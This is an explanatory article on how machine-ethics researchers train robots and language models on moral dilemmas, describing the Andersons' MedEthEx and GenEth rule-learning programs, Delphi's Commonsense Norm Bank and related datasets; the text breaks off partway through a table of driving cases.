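# Teaching Robots Moral Reasoning from Dilemmas: Symbolic, Machine-Learning and Hybrid Methods

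## What does it mean to teach a robot moral reasoning from dilemmas?

In machine ethics, computer scientists and philosophers try to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. One method is to train a machine on moral dilemmas, which are choices between actions that are all open to some moral objection. People supply the right answer to each dilemma, and a program looks for a rule or statistical pattern that reproduces those answers. Researchers hope the rule or pattern will also give acceptable answers in situations that nobody wrote down in advance. Since the early 2000s, they have used this method to build advice software, models that judge written descriptions of conduct, and robot controllers.

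A care robot that reminds patients to take their medicine faces a small dilemma when a mentally competent adult refuses a dose. Another reminder might prevent harm, but a robot that keeps asking, or reports the refusal to a doctor too soon, fails to respect the patient's right to decide. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, programmed a humanoid robot called Nao to make this choice and described it in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, October 2010). A doctor first enters when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could cause, how much benefit the patient could lose, and how quickly each could happen. The robot uses this information to calculate how far each option satisfies or violates three duties, and recalculates as time passes. It reminds the patient once doing so becomes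 preferable to staying silent, and e-mails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

A learning program, rather than a person, used cases to derive the rule for when a reminder becomes preferable. To give a program a case, people first break each action down into ethically relevant features, the properties that count for or against it. Here these are harm, benefit to the patient, and respect for the patient's autonomy. Each feature has a corresponding duty to increase or reduce it. The philosopher W. D. Ross called such duties prima facie, meaning that each holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. For example, a person may break a trivial promise to prevent serious harm, although keeping promises is a duty. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), which describes a program that derives such rules in dialogue with ethicists, represents features and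 duties as whole numbers and characterises an action, for ethical purposes, by those numbers alone.

Each case also needs a label, the answer people give to it, and the labelled cases together form the training set. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) uses a closely related dilemma, in which a health worker must either accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It scores how far each action satisfies or violates a duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. In one case, a patient with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again scores +2 for preventing harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for respecting autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2 on the same duties. Trying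 again has the higher total, +3 against −2, but the label is "accept" because the decision is fully the patient's own. In another case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would bring a few more months of fairly painless life, having become convinced, against clear evidence, that the cancer is gone. Less is at stake in this case, but the label is "try again", so the program must learn to produce both answers.

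Moral labels differ from the labels that engineers use to train an image classifier. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) pointed out that there is an objective fact about which animal a picture shows, whereas philosophers dispute whether objective moral values exist. A moral label records somebody's judgement, so a system that matches every label can still be wrong if the judgements behind the labels are wrong.

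### Written principles, learned patterns and hybrids

This work draws on two engineering traditions, symbolic methods and machine learning. Symbolic methods reason with explicit, readable rules and facts. For example, a program might contain the rule that a health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal, and use logical deduction to apply it to a patient. Machine-learning methods fit a model, often a statistical one, to data. Training a neural network adjusts many numerical weights until the outputs match the labels, and people cannot read those weights as a rule.

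Methods also differ in where their moral content comes from. *Artificial Morality*, a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach, sorted the strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen kept this division in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. A top-down designer programs in stated principles, such as an ethical theory or a list of duties. A bottom-up designer starts from examples or experience. This division does not exactly match the one between symbolic and machine-learning methods. The reminder robot's rule is symbolic, since a person can read it, but it came bottom-up from labelled cases, and the three duties it weighs came top-down from medical ethics.

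Bottom-up learning does not have to start from dilemmas either. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, drew on child development to distinguish learning by observation from learning by instruction. Children notice what people regularly do and how others react when someone departs from it, and they take a severe reaction as a sign of a strict rule. Observation fails when the norm is *not* to do something, or when the learner has never been in the relevant setting, and then someone has to teach the rule. A labelled dilemma is this kind of instruction, and a robot can learn from it without the years of home life that a child gets.

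Allen (2010), in the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, observed that written rules make ethical commitments explicit and can be used to explain a decision. In a closed setting with few options, designers can also foresee the situations and fix the preferred action for each. But in open settings, it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply everywhere without ambiguity. "Never borrow a tool without asking" is a sound rule, but sometimes borrowing without asking is acceptable and perhaps even obligatory. Tolmeijer and colleagues noted that if a program must follow its rules strictly, each exception makes the rule longer, and that rules can also conflict.

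Other principles fail because no machine could finish the calculation they require. A utilitarian judges an action by the total well-being that results, and an action's consequences have no natural end. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, concluded that for this reason some key principles seem to be beyond effective computation. A machine with a workable set of constraints would have what they called "bounded morality", meaning it would behave inoffensively as long as every situation fit what its designers had predicted.

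Learned models are better at responding to new situations with limited information. But Allen said that once they become complex, it is often unclear why a particular outcome occurred. They also inherit the errors and inconsistencies of the people who labelled the data. Tolmeijer and colleagues warned that a machine might also learn the wrong rule from its examples, or be unable to reliably extend what it has learned to cases unlike them.

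Since each approach is weak roughly where the other is strong, many authors conclude that a robot needs both. In Allen's version, training gives the robot quick, fundamentally sound reactions, and the robot applies explicit principles afterwards. If it finds that it damaged someone's welfare or violated someone's rights, it should retrain its reactions or revise its principles. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who worked on battlefield robots, also added a check before the robot acts. A component called the ethical governor applies rules such as the Geneva Conventions, which Arkin treated as known and fixed.

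This argument is good evidence that neither approach is enough alone, but weaker evidence that combining them will work. A layer of rules can correct only the kinds of error that its writers foresaw, so the problem of missing cases returns on a smaller scale. Allen acknowledged the difficulty, and thought that a robot able to revise its own principles was perhaps where the project becomes science fiction.

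### From a description to an action

Every system that learns from dilemmas goes through the same five steps, and the families part company at different ones.

| Step | Symbolic | Machine learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the situation | People name the features and score them | The model takes in text, images or numbers, often without named features | The model may take raw input, but the rules need named features |
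| Obtain a judgement | Usually a few experts agree on the better action | Often a large number of people supply labels | People supply labels, and designers also write principles |
| Learn a rule or model | A program searches for a readable rule that fits the cases | Training adjusts numerical weights to fit the labels | Training produces a model, and explicit rules stand beside it |
| Apply it to a new case | Logical deduction | The model computes a score, a category or a sentence | The rules check, limit or correct the model's output |
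| Act | The program advises a person or controls a robot | The same | The same, sometimes with a last check by the rules |

In a purely top-down system, unlike the others, an engineer writes the rule rather than having the system learn it. People's judgements serve at most to test the rule.

Much of the moral judgment goes into describing a dilemma for the program, although the literature pays most attention to the learning step. In the antibiotic case, somebody had to decide that the refusal was fully autonomous before the program received any numbers, and that decision nearly determines the answer. The reminder robot likewise gets its estimates of harm and benefit from a doctor. Such a system learns how to weigh considerations that people have already recognised, but it does not learn from the numbers how to recognise them in a room with an upset patient. A model that reads ordinary language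 does more of this recognition itself, but nobody can be sure which features it has used.

In all three families, the last step raises the question of what to do when people disagree about the answer. Anderson and Anderson held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues objected that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension. For example, if the reminder robot stays silent because the case is contested, it has in practice accepted the patient's refusal.

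### From expert cases to language models

One of the earliest systems, Bruce McLaren's 2003 program, took a new dilemma in engineering ethics and predicted which stored principles and past cases were relevant to it, leaving the judgement to the user. In 2005 researchers presented a wide range of approaches at a symposium on machine ethics. In their 2006 article, Allen and colleagues listed a learning model based on prima facie duties, an attempt to mechanise deontic logic (the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition), a neural network that evaluated ethical decisions, and a tool for analysing rules through cases. Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor trained neural networks to classify acts of killing and of allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, given their motives and consequences. Also in 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University proposed mining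 the web for what people had considered acceptable and using the statistics to answer new questions. By 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues had found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines.

The Hokkaido proposal anticipated later systems. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on a very large collection of crowd workers' moral judgements. Some systems from 2025 and 2026 are hybrids in which explicit rules check or correct what a model has learned from people. General-purpose language models can now discuss moral dilemmas fluently without a dedicated set of dilemmas, because they are trained on general text and on people's preferences among answers. A training set of dilemmas is therefore no longer the only way to get a moral answer from a machine, but it is still useful for tracing a rule to the cases it came from or for testing whether the answers are good.

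### Judging, explaining and acting

Discussing a dilemma fluently also does not guarantee acting well in one. A system may judge an action, explain its judgement, or act on it, and doing one of these well does not show that it can do the others.

A system that only judges returns a verdict such as "acceptable", or a point on a scale. MedEthEx, a 2006 program for refusals of treatment, was an adviser of this kind. Anderson and colleagues began with advice for practical reasons. An adviser can serve a small group of people in a limited range of circumstances, and the public will probably accept it more easily than a machine that acts. Its users can supply the facts of the case, which a robot would have to find out. It can also leave the decision to them when even the experts disagree.

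Explaining a verdict requires more than reaching it. Anderson and Anderson's rule was readable, so they could trace a chosen action to the clause that decided it, and that clause to the cases it came from. A neural network trained only on labels provides no such trace. A language model readily gives reasons, but it generates them as further text, and they may not match the process that produced the verdict.

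To act, a robot must connect its judgement to sensors, timing and movement. Nao could find the patient, walk over, bring the medicine and speak, but it decided only whether and when to remind the patient, whether to accept a refusal, and whether to notify the doctor. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

The philosopher James Moor's much-cited 2006 classification sorts machines differently from the abilities above. An ethical-impact agent has moral effects simply by doing its job, like an assembly-line robot that displaces a worker. An implicit ethical agent, such as an aircraft's autopilot, is designed to be safe but has no ethics in its software. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning to reach its decisions. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, and at present only humans qualify, partly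 because they have consciousness and free will. Researchers who train machines on dilemmas mostly want to build explicit ethical agents. The reminder robot is one, since anyone can read the principle it follows. A neural network trained on the same cases is harder to classify, because moral examples shaped all its decisions but nobody can find a moral premise inside it.

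## What do the training sets contain, and who supplies the right answers?

The moral examples in training sets take very different forms. Some are short rows of numbers, some are rulings by a professional board, and many are single sentences that crowd workers wrote or judged online. The form matters because a program cannot learn to weigh a consideration that is missing from its examples, and it cannot learn how people settle a conflict of duties if no duties conflict in those examples.

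### Cases from experts

The Andersons' training sets are the smallest. One for driving has only six cases, and ethicists supply the labels. The program receives no description of what happened in a case. For the refused antibiotic, it gets only six scores and the label "accept". The scores cover every consideration that may count, but the program doesn't get the ethicists' argument for putting autonomy first. The training sets also contain no disagreement, because the Andersons use only cases on which ethicists agree.

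Marcello Guarini's few dozen vignettes about killing and allowing to die are almost as compact. Each one names the person who acts, the person affected, and a motive or a consequence. In a typical entry, Jill kills Jack in self-defence, and the label is "acceptable". Guarini's network received no score for how strongly self-defence counts, so it had to learn this from the labels. But it didn't have to find the motive in a longer account of events, because the vignette already singled it out.

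Engineering rulings contain much more explanation. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States has a Board of Ethical Review that publishes opinions on disputed conduct, and Bruce McLaren's 2003 program drew on fewer than 200 of its cases. In one, tenants sue the owner of an apartment building over defects, and the owner's attorney hires an engineer to inspect it. The engineer finds structural faults that endanger the tenants and that the lawsuit does not mention. The attorney asks the engineer to keep the findings confidential, and the engineer does. The board ruled this unethical because protecting the public outweighs a client's confidentiality. The case involves a real conflict between two duties, and the entry includes a verdict and written reasons that cite the profession's code. People had to do the work of translating each case into a restricted vocabulary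 of actions and events before the program could compare them.

### Forced choices and scenarios generated from rules

Millions of people can label a dilemma if it takes only a few seconds to answer. The Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016, collected about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. Each choice concerns a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one scene, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Software generated the scenes by varying nine attributes, including the number of people, their ages and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

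A learning program can use those attributes directly as features, and the choices show how respondents weigh one against another, such as saving younger people against saving more people. Visitors gave no reasons, so the data contain little evidence of why they chose as they did. Every outcome was also certain, whereas a real car could only estimate who is ahead and what would happen to them.

A list of moral rules can also be used to generate scenarios. In 2023 Scherrer and colleagues used the philosopher Bernard Gert's rules, such as "do not kill", to create MoralChoice. It has 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Each scenario offers two actions, and three annotators marked which of Gert's rules each action breaks. For an ambiguous scenario, these labels show what counts against each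 action but not which one to choose.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reuses only the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios in which the annotators agreed that exactly one action breaks the rule behind the scenario. One reason it gives for choosing MoralChoice is that language models have probably read about trolley and lifeboat problems during training and may repeat memorised answers. Newly written cases reduce that risk, but scenarios generated from a codebook won't cover considerations that the codebook leaves out.

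### Sentences and stories from crowds

The largest collections of written examples come from crowd workers. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 "rules of thumb" about 104,000 everyday situations. The situations are single sentences from the Dear Abby advice column, two Reddit forums and a collection of short stories. Workers wrote one to five rules for each, as if teaching a five-year-old the basics of acceptable conduct. In one situation, the narrator punches a friend who stole from them. Workers wrote that injuring people is unacceptable, people should not steal, betraying a friend is bad, and it is OK to want revenge.

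Workers then annotated the rules with 12 attributes, such as whether the action is legal, how much cultural pressure surrounds it, and how many people the worker guessed would agree.

Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) gave crowd workers some of these rules as writing prompts for *Moral Stories*. Each story has seven sentences: the rule, a situation, a goal, an action that respects the rule, its consequence, an action that breaks the rule, and its consequence. In one story the rule is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his energetic border collie. If he walks her on the leash for an hour, she flops on the floor at home. If he lets her run free, she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control. About 12,000 of the 14,000 stories passed a round of checking.

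*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which has more than 130,000 examples in five groups: justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Most examples require a yes-or-no judgement, but the well-being examples require choosing the more pleasant of two events. In one commonsense example, labelled "wrong", the narrator gets their brother a skateboard because he is in a wheelchair. Workers wrote the short commonsense scenarios in pairs, one clearly wrong and one not, and other workers relabelled them. The long scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

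*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, each judged by three workers. The workers recorded whether the post was offensive, whether its author meant to offend, and which group it targeted. They also wrote out the stereotype it implied. For a remark that "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the implied stereotype is that women are less qualified. Pairs of workers agreed about 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive.

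### Assembling Commonsense Norm Bank

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined these four collections into Commonsense Norm Bank, the training set for Delphi. Of its 1.7 million judgements, about 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, 144,000 from Moral Stories, 28,000 from Social Bias Frames and 21,000 from ETHICS. A fifth source, Scruples, adds about 28,000 comparisons between two situations, a task outside Delphi's intended use.

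The total is so large partly because Jiang and colleagues used templates to reword each judgement several times. They extracted the action from a rule of thumb, for example changing plans for a good reason, and presented it as a statement and as a question, both with and without the original situation. All four versions carry the label "It's okay". They also turned rules into claims for Delphi to accept or reject. For example, Delphi should accept that it is okay to turn down trips one does not want to attend, and reject the reversed claim that this is wrong.

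Each of the 12,000 moral stories supplies two actions, and each action appears in six wordings, making 144,000 entries. Only the short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS are included, each in two wordings. Dividing every collection by its number of wordings leaves roughly 290,000 distinct judged actions, so the figure of 1.7 million overstates how often a person made a moral judgement. In Moral Stories, nobody judged the actions separately, because workers were asked to write one good and one bad action.

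The conversion also discarded information. Delphi's training entries keep a three-way label (good, bad or a matter of discretion) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". They omit the stereotypes that workers wrote for Social Bias Frames and most of the attributes in Social Chemistry, including legality and expected agreement. A post got the label "bad" if it was offensive or merely lewd. Workers wrote the Social Chemistry phrases, but the phrases for the other three collections come from lists that the researchers wrote by hand.

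*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025 journal version) describes the labellers as mainly educated, white crowd workers in the United States. Only 137 people worked on Social Chemistry, an average of more than 2,000 rules of thumb each. Of these workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. White workers made up 82% of the pool for Social Bias Frames and 77% for Moral Stories. ETHICS has no such figures, but its data came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. A model trained on such a group's answers can at best predict what similar people would answer, and whether those answers have any moral authority is a separate question.

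### Corrections after the system has answered or acted

When training data comes from corrections, the system answers first and people respond. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries through its website. Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 of them, many about gender, race or other social identities, and asked crowd workers to correct any answers they thought wrong. At least three workers responded to each query, producing about 200,000 new question-and-answer pairs.

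The same format suits an agent that acts. If the reminder robot e-mails a doctor too soon and a nurse marks this as a mistake, the entry would contain the situation, the robot's action and the nurse's verdict. Corrections are useful because they focus on errors the system actually makes. But they don't cover situations it has not yet met, and a verdict of "wrong" doesn't show which feature of the situation made the action wrong.

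| Training set | Number of cases | Who labels | Are reasons recorded? | What happens to disagreement | Who finds the relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty scores (the Andersons) | A handful per domain | Ethicists | No, only the scores | Contested cases stay out | People, who hand them over as numbers |
| Vignettes (Guarini) | A few dozen | The researcher | No | None on record | People, who name the motive or consequence |
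| Engineering rulings (McLaren) | Fewer than 200 | A professional board | Yes, in full | The board gives one ruling | People, who recode each case |
| Moral Machine | About 40 million choices | Website visitors | No | Individual choices remain, but summaries average them | Software sets them in advance |
| MoralChoice | 1,367 scenarios | Three annotators | Only which rule an action breaks | Agreement counts remain | The annotators mark broken rules |
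| Social Chemistry 101 | 292,000 rules | Crowd workers | Partly, as attributes | Conflicting rules stand side by side | Workers mark some of them |
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 | Crowd workers and Reddit voters | No | Low-agreement cases drop out | The system |
| Moral Stories | 12,000 stories | Crowd workers | Yes, a rule and consequences | Controversial rules stay out | The story states the rule |
| Social Bias Frames | 44,671 posts | Three crowd workers per post | Yes, the implied stereotype | Three sets of answers per post | Workers mark them |
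| Commonsense Norm Bank | 1.7 million judgements | The crowds behind its sources | Mostly dropped | Mostly dropped | The system |
| Corrections to Delphi | 78,131 queries | At least three crowd workers each | No | Several answers per query | The system |

Small training sets built by experts contain the most complete reasons for their verdicts. Large crowdsourced sets usually contain only the verdicts, so the system has to find the relevant features itself and may choose the wrong ones.

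### What unambiguous cases leave out

Many of these entries are not dilemmas. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the ETHICS cases to be unambiguous and discarded scenarios if the workers who relabelled them disagreed. They kept a long Reddit scenario only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of the voters agreed. For example, "I broke into a building" is labelled wrong, even though a firefighter might have to do it. According to its documentation, the dataset is not meant for moral dilemmas. About 1,000 contested Reddit cases form a separate unlabelled set, used only to test whether a model can detect that people disagree.

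Moral Stories excludes conflict in another way. Both of James's actions tire out the dog, because the instructions required each action to achieve the goal. He therefore gives up nothing mentioned in the story by choosing the good action. Social Chemistry does record conflicting rules, which Forbes and colleagues called the key ingredients of moral dilemmas, but nobody was asked for an overall verdict on punching the friend who stole. Norm Bank then splits the rules into separate entries, so Delphi is trained on the judgments that injuring people is unacceptable and that wanting revenge is OK, but not on which matters more here.

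A system can still learn from such material which features count, whether they count for or against an action, and what the usual exceptions are. But a case that involves only one consideration does not show how much it weighs against others. A model could learn from thousands of sentences that treating the sick is good and that overriding people's decisions is bad, and still have no basis for deciding whether to treat the patient who refuses the antibiotic.

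The "requests" examples in ETHICS are a partial exception, because they set a duty to do as asked against an excuse. When someone asks for a bottle of soda to be opened, "But you don't drink soda" is a reasonable reply, and "But I don't drink soda" is not. These are small conflicts with clear answers. Norm Bank does not include them, but it does contain many actions with added context, some of which presumably involve competing considerations. Jiang and colleagues found that only about 7% of its training situations lacked a preposition, conjunction or similar word that signals context. Counting such words overstates the number of conflicts, since a phrase like "with a friend" adds context without adding a conflict. The "discretion" label covers actions with little moral significance, such as eating apples, so it does not mark the hard choices that divide people.

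### Dilemma collections from 2025 and 2026

Several newer collections keep the disagreement that earlier ones removed. Most of their makers wanted to test language models or study people, but the data could also be used to train a robot. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses 22,451 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, with titles such as "AITA for not paying for my brother's graduate school?" The dilemmas have 684,360 comments, about 30 each, and every comment gives a verdict and a reason. Each dilemma also has a consensus score, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for complete agreement. A model can learn from this data to predict how divided people will be, and can draw on the arguments of both sides.

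How researchers filter the forum's posts strongly affects how much disagreement a dataset contains. ETHICS kept only near-unanimous Reddit cases, whereas *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) kept the 1,000 most contested of 3,272 posts. Training only on the near-unanimous cases would suggest that moral questions have obvious answers, while training only on the contested ones would suggest that they never do. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) covers the range from unanimous cases to even splits, with 135 dilemmas and 54,827 verdicts. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS with about 78,000 examples, still leaves out cases with split evaluations.

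Forum verdicts are an imperfect fit for robots because they assign blame to a person, often after the event, and do not necessarily identify the best available action. The forum also lets readers answer that nobody was at fault, that everybody was, or that they need more information. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* drops these answers, which make up only 1.4% of the total. Yet "nobody was at fault" is a natural response when every option had a drawback, and "more information needed" may be the most useful answer for a robot to learn.

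People can disagree about a dilemma even when they are told the consequences. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas, each with its consequences written out. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.92 for what would benefit the person described, but only 0.32 to 0.36 for which action was preferable. Three annotators is a small sample, but their answers suggest that people can agree on a relevant feature and still weigh it differently. A majority vote then settled each case, so a system trained on the results would get a single answer with no sign of the disagreement.

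Language models now also help to write the examples. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) used two OpenAI models to generate dilemmas in the style of four existing ones. Each entry has possible actions, their consequences, precepts that each express a single value, and the reasoning that links them. Judges from a pool of eight people with at least graduate-level education then evaluated the reasoning. This method makes it easy to obtain explicit reasons in quantity, but the judges are checking a model's account of what matters and may not notice a consideration missing from it.

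*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) adds cases in which the machine itself must decide. Of its 307 dilemmas, 156 concern people who want advice and 151 concern AI agents working in settings such as business, healthcare and education. The second group is closer to the reminder robot's situation than a Reddit quarrel is, because the machine must choose what to do rather than judge who is to blame.

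## How can a logical rule be learned from a few expert cases?

Six driving cases can be enough for inductive logic programming, though they are far too few to train a neural network. Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from positive and negative examples of a relation. In the Andersons' work the relation is "the first action is ethically preferable to the second". In the case of the refused antibiotic, the ordered pair "accept, try again" is a positive example, and the reversed pair is a negative one. The program searches for a rule that is true of every positive example (complete) and of no negative example (consistent). Such a rule is usually also true of pairs outside the training set, so it can cover cases that no expert has judged.

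The Andersons turned to learning because Ross's ethical theory gives no rule for resolving conflicts between duties. Their first program, Jeremy, followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. Its user rated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would give each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and estimated how likely this was. The program multiplied the two figures and added up the results. Anderson and colleagues thought a machine could do this arithmetic at least as well as a person, but objected that utilitarianism can permit killing one person to save five. Ross's list of prima facie duties avoids that result, but when duties conflict, he only advises people to use their intuition, which lets them excuse whatever they feel like doing.

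To fill the gap, Anderson and colleagues borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which moves back and forth between particular judgements and general principles. Their program derives a principle from cases on which ethicists agree. The ethicists then test the principle on more cases, and it is revised whenever it gives a wrong answer.

### MedEthEx and the limits of fixed weights

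*MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) applied this method to the dilemma of a competent patient who refuses treatment, and presented the work as a first step towards machines that deal with patients in an ethically sensitive way. The dilemma has 18 possible cases because there are three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit, and a refusal that may or may not be fully autonomous. The right answers came from a book on medical decisions by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist.

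Four of the 18 cases served as training cases. Two were the antibiotic and chemotherapy cases. In the third, a patient refuses medicine for the symptoms of a passing virus because of untrue rumours that it is unsafe. Little is at stake, so the doctor should accept the refusal. In the fourth, a patient with a large noncancerous growth on the face refuses simple, safe surgery because of depression caused by the growth. Surgery could transform this patient's life, so the doctor should try again.

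For each duty, the program subtracts the worse action's score from the better action's score. A positive difference means that the duty favours the better action.

| Case | Better action | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2. Virus symptoms | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4. Facial growth | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

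A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and choose the action with the higher weighted total. Anderson and colleagues said that such weights cannot express how the duties relate, and these four cases are enough to prove it. If the weights are *h* for harm, *g* for good and *a* for autonomy, the program gets case 1 right only if 3*a* is greater than 4(*h* + *g*). It gets case 3 right only if *h* + *g* is greater than *a*, which makes 4(*h* + *g*) greater than 4*a*. Together these conditions require 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*, which is possible only if *a* is negative. Cases 2 and 4 rule that out, because they require *a* to be greater than *g* and less than 2*g*, so both must be positive.

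The proof depends on the scale, however. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, weights of 11, 6 and 10 would give the right answer in all 18 cases. (This calculation does not appear in the Andersons' papers.) A fully autonomous refusal is meant to decide the case, but on the original scale, accepting one scores only a point more than accepting a doubtful refusal. That difference is too small for a weighted sum to make the refusal decisive, though a rule with thresholds can do so.

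MedEthEx learned a rule with four alternative clauses, any one of which is enough to make the first action preferable:

- Autonomy favours the first action by at least 3.
- The difference is at least −1 for harm, −3 for good and −1 for autonomy.
- Harm favours the first action by at least 1, and autonomy is no lower than −2.
- Good favours the first action by at least 3, and autonomy is no lower than −2.

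Under the learned rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is less than fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any preventable harm or the loss of a large benefit. The rule gives the accepted answer in the 14 cases not used to train the program. Anderson and colleagues found it philosophically interesting because it supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. But their scale builds in much of the rule. It has only two levels for the patient's autonomy, and a fully autonomous refusal is always accepted, so the program only had to learn how much harm or benefit justifies challenging a refusal that is not fully autonomous.

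Later papers sometimes describe MedEthEx as a program that adds up weighted duties. That is the method its makers rejected.

### How GenEth raises its bounds

MedEthEx had its three duties and their scales defined in advance. GenEth, the more general program, starts with no features and adds them as an ethicist enters cases. The ethicist names a feature and says whether it is present in the better or the worse action. The program then infers a duty from this, such as a duty to maximise a feature that is present in the better action.

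A case is again a list of differences between the duty scores of two actions. Anderson and Anderson define a principle as a set of alternative clauses, each giving a lower bound for every difference. With two duties, for example, a clause might hold when the first difference is at least −2 and the second is at least 1. One action is preferable to another if at least one clause holds.

The program starts with the most general principle possible, in which every bound is at its minimum. All cases satisfy this principle, including the negative ones, so it makes all actions equally preferable. The program then raises the bounds until no negative case satisfies the principle. If this also excludes a positive case, the program adds a new clause with its bounds at the minimum and raises them until no negative case satisfies the clause but at least one of the excluded positive cases still does. It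 repeats this until every positive case satisfies some clause.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist names three features: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. On these features, taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The car should leave the driver alone, so subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives the positive case, (0, 0, 2). The reverse subtraction gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2).

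Each score runs from −1 to 1, so each difference runs from −2 to 2. The starting principle is (−2, −2, −2), which both cases satisfy. The first two bounds can't separate the cases, because both cases have a difference of 0 for each. Raising the third bound to −1 excludes the negative case and keeps the positive one. The principle is now (−2, −2, −1), so an action is acceptable unless it is worse for the driver's autonomy by 2.

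In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing in the way, and the car should take control. The positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The program starts again from (−2, −2, −2), now with two positive cases to cover and two negative cases to exclude. It raises the autonomy bound to −1 to exclude (0, 0, −2), and the lane bound to −1 to exclude (0, −2, 2). The resulting clause, (−2, −1, −1), covers the first positive case but not the second, whose autonomy difference is −2. The program therefore adds a second clause, (−2, 1, −2), with the lane bound raised to 1. This clause covers the second positive case and neither negative case.

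After two cases, one action is preferable to another if it is better for staying in lane by at least 1, or if it is not worse by 2 on either lane-keeping or autonomy. The program learned this rule from the cases, though a patient person could have worked it out by hand.

### When two cases contradict each other

Two cases with identical scores can't have opposite answers. If an ethicist enters such a pair, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must either change one of the answers or find a difference that the scores don't reflect. That difference may be a new feature or a greater degree of an existing one.

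If two cases get the same scores but call for different actions, the ethicist has to add a feature or extend a scale. Suppose the only features were autonomy and the speed limit. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital would get the same scores as a driver going equally fast for no reason, although the car should leave the first alone and stop the second. The ethicist would have to add a feature, such as preventing harm to people. Similarly, slight and extreme speeding could both score −1 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the car should tolerate only slight speeding, the ethicist would have to extend the scale to −2. In the Andersons' example, the hospital case includes the harm feature, and the driver who greatly exceeds the limit scores −2 for speed.

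This procedure forces ethicists to say what distinguishes two cases that they judge differently. The Andersons also expect it to help when ethicists disagree, by showing whether they see different features, see different degrees of a feature, or weigh the features differently. However, the program detects a contradiction only if the scores match exactly, so an ethicist who has made an inconsistent judgement can remove the warning by changing a score by one point.

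### The six-case driving principle

The full training set has five features and six cases. The last column gives the differences for collision, lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm to people, in that order.

| Case | Better action | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver avoids an object by moving to a clear lane | Leave alone | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
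| 3. Driver speeds to hospital with a passenger | Leave alone | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
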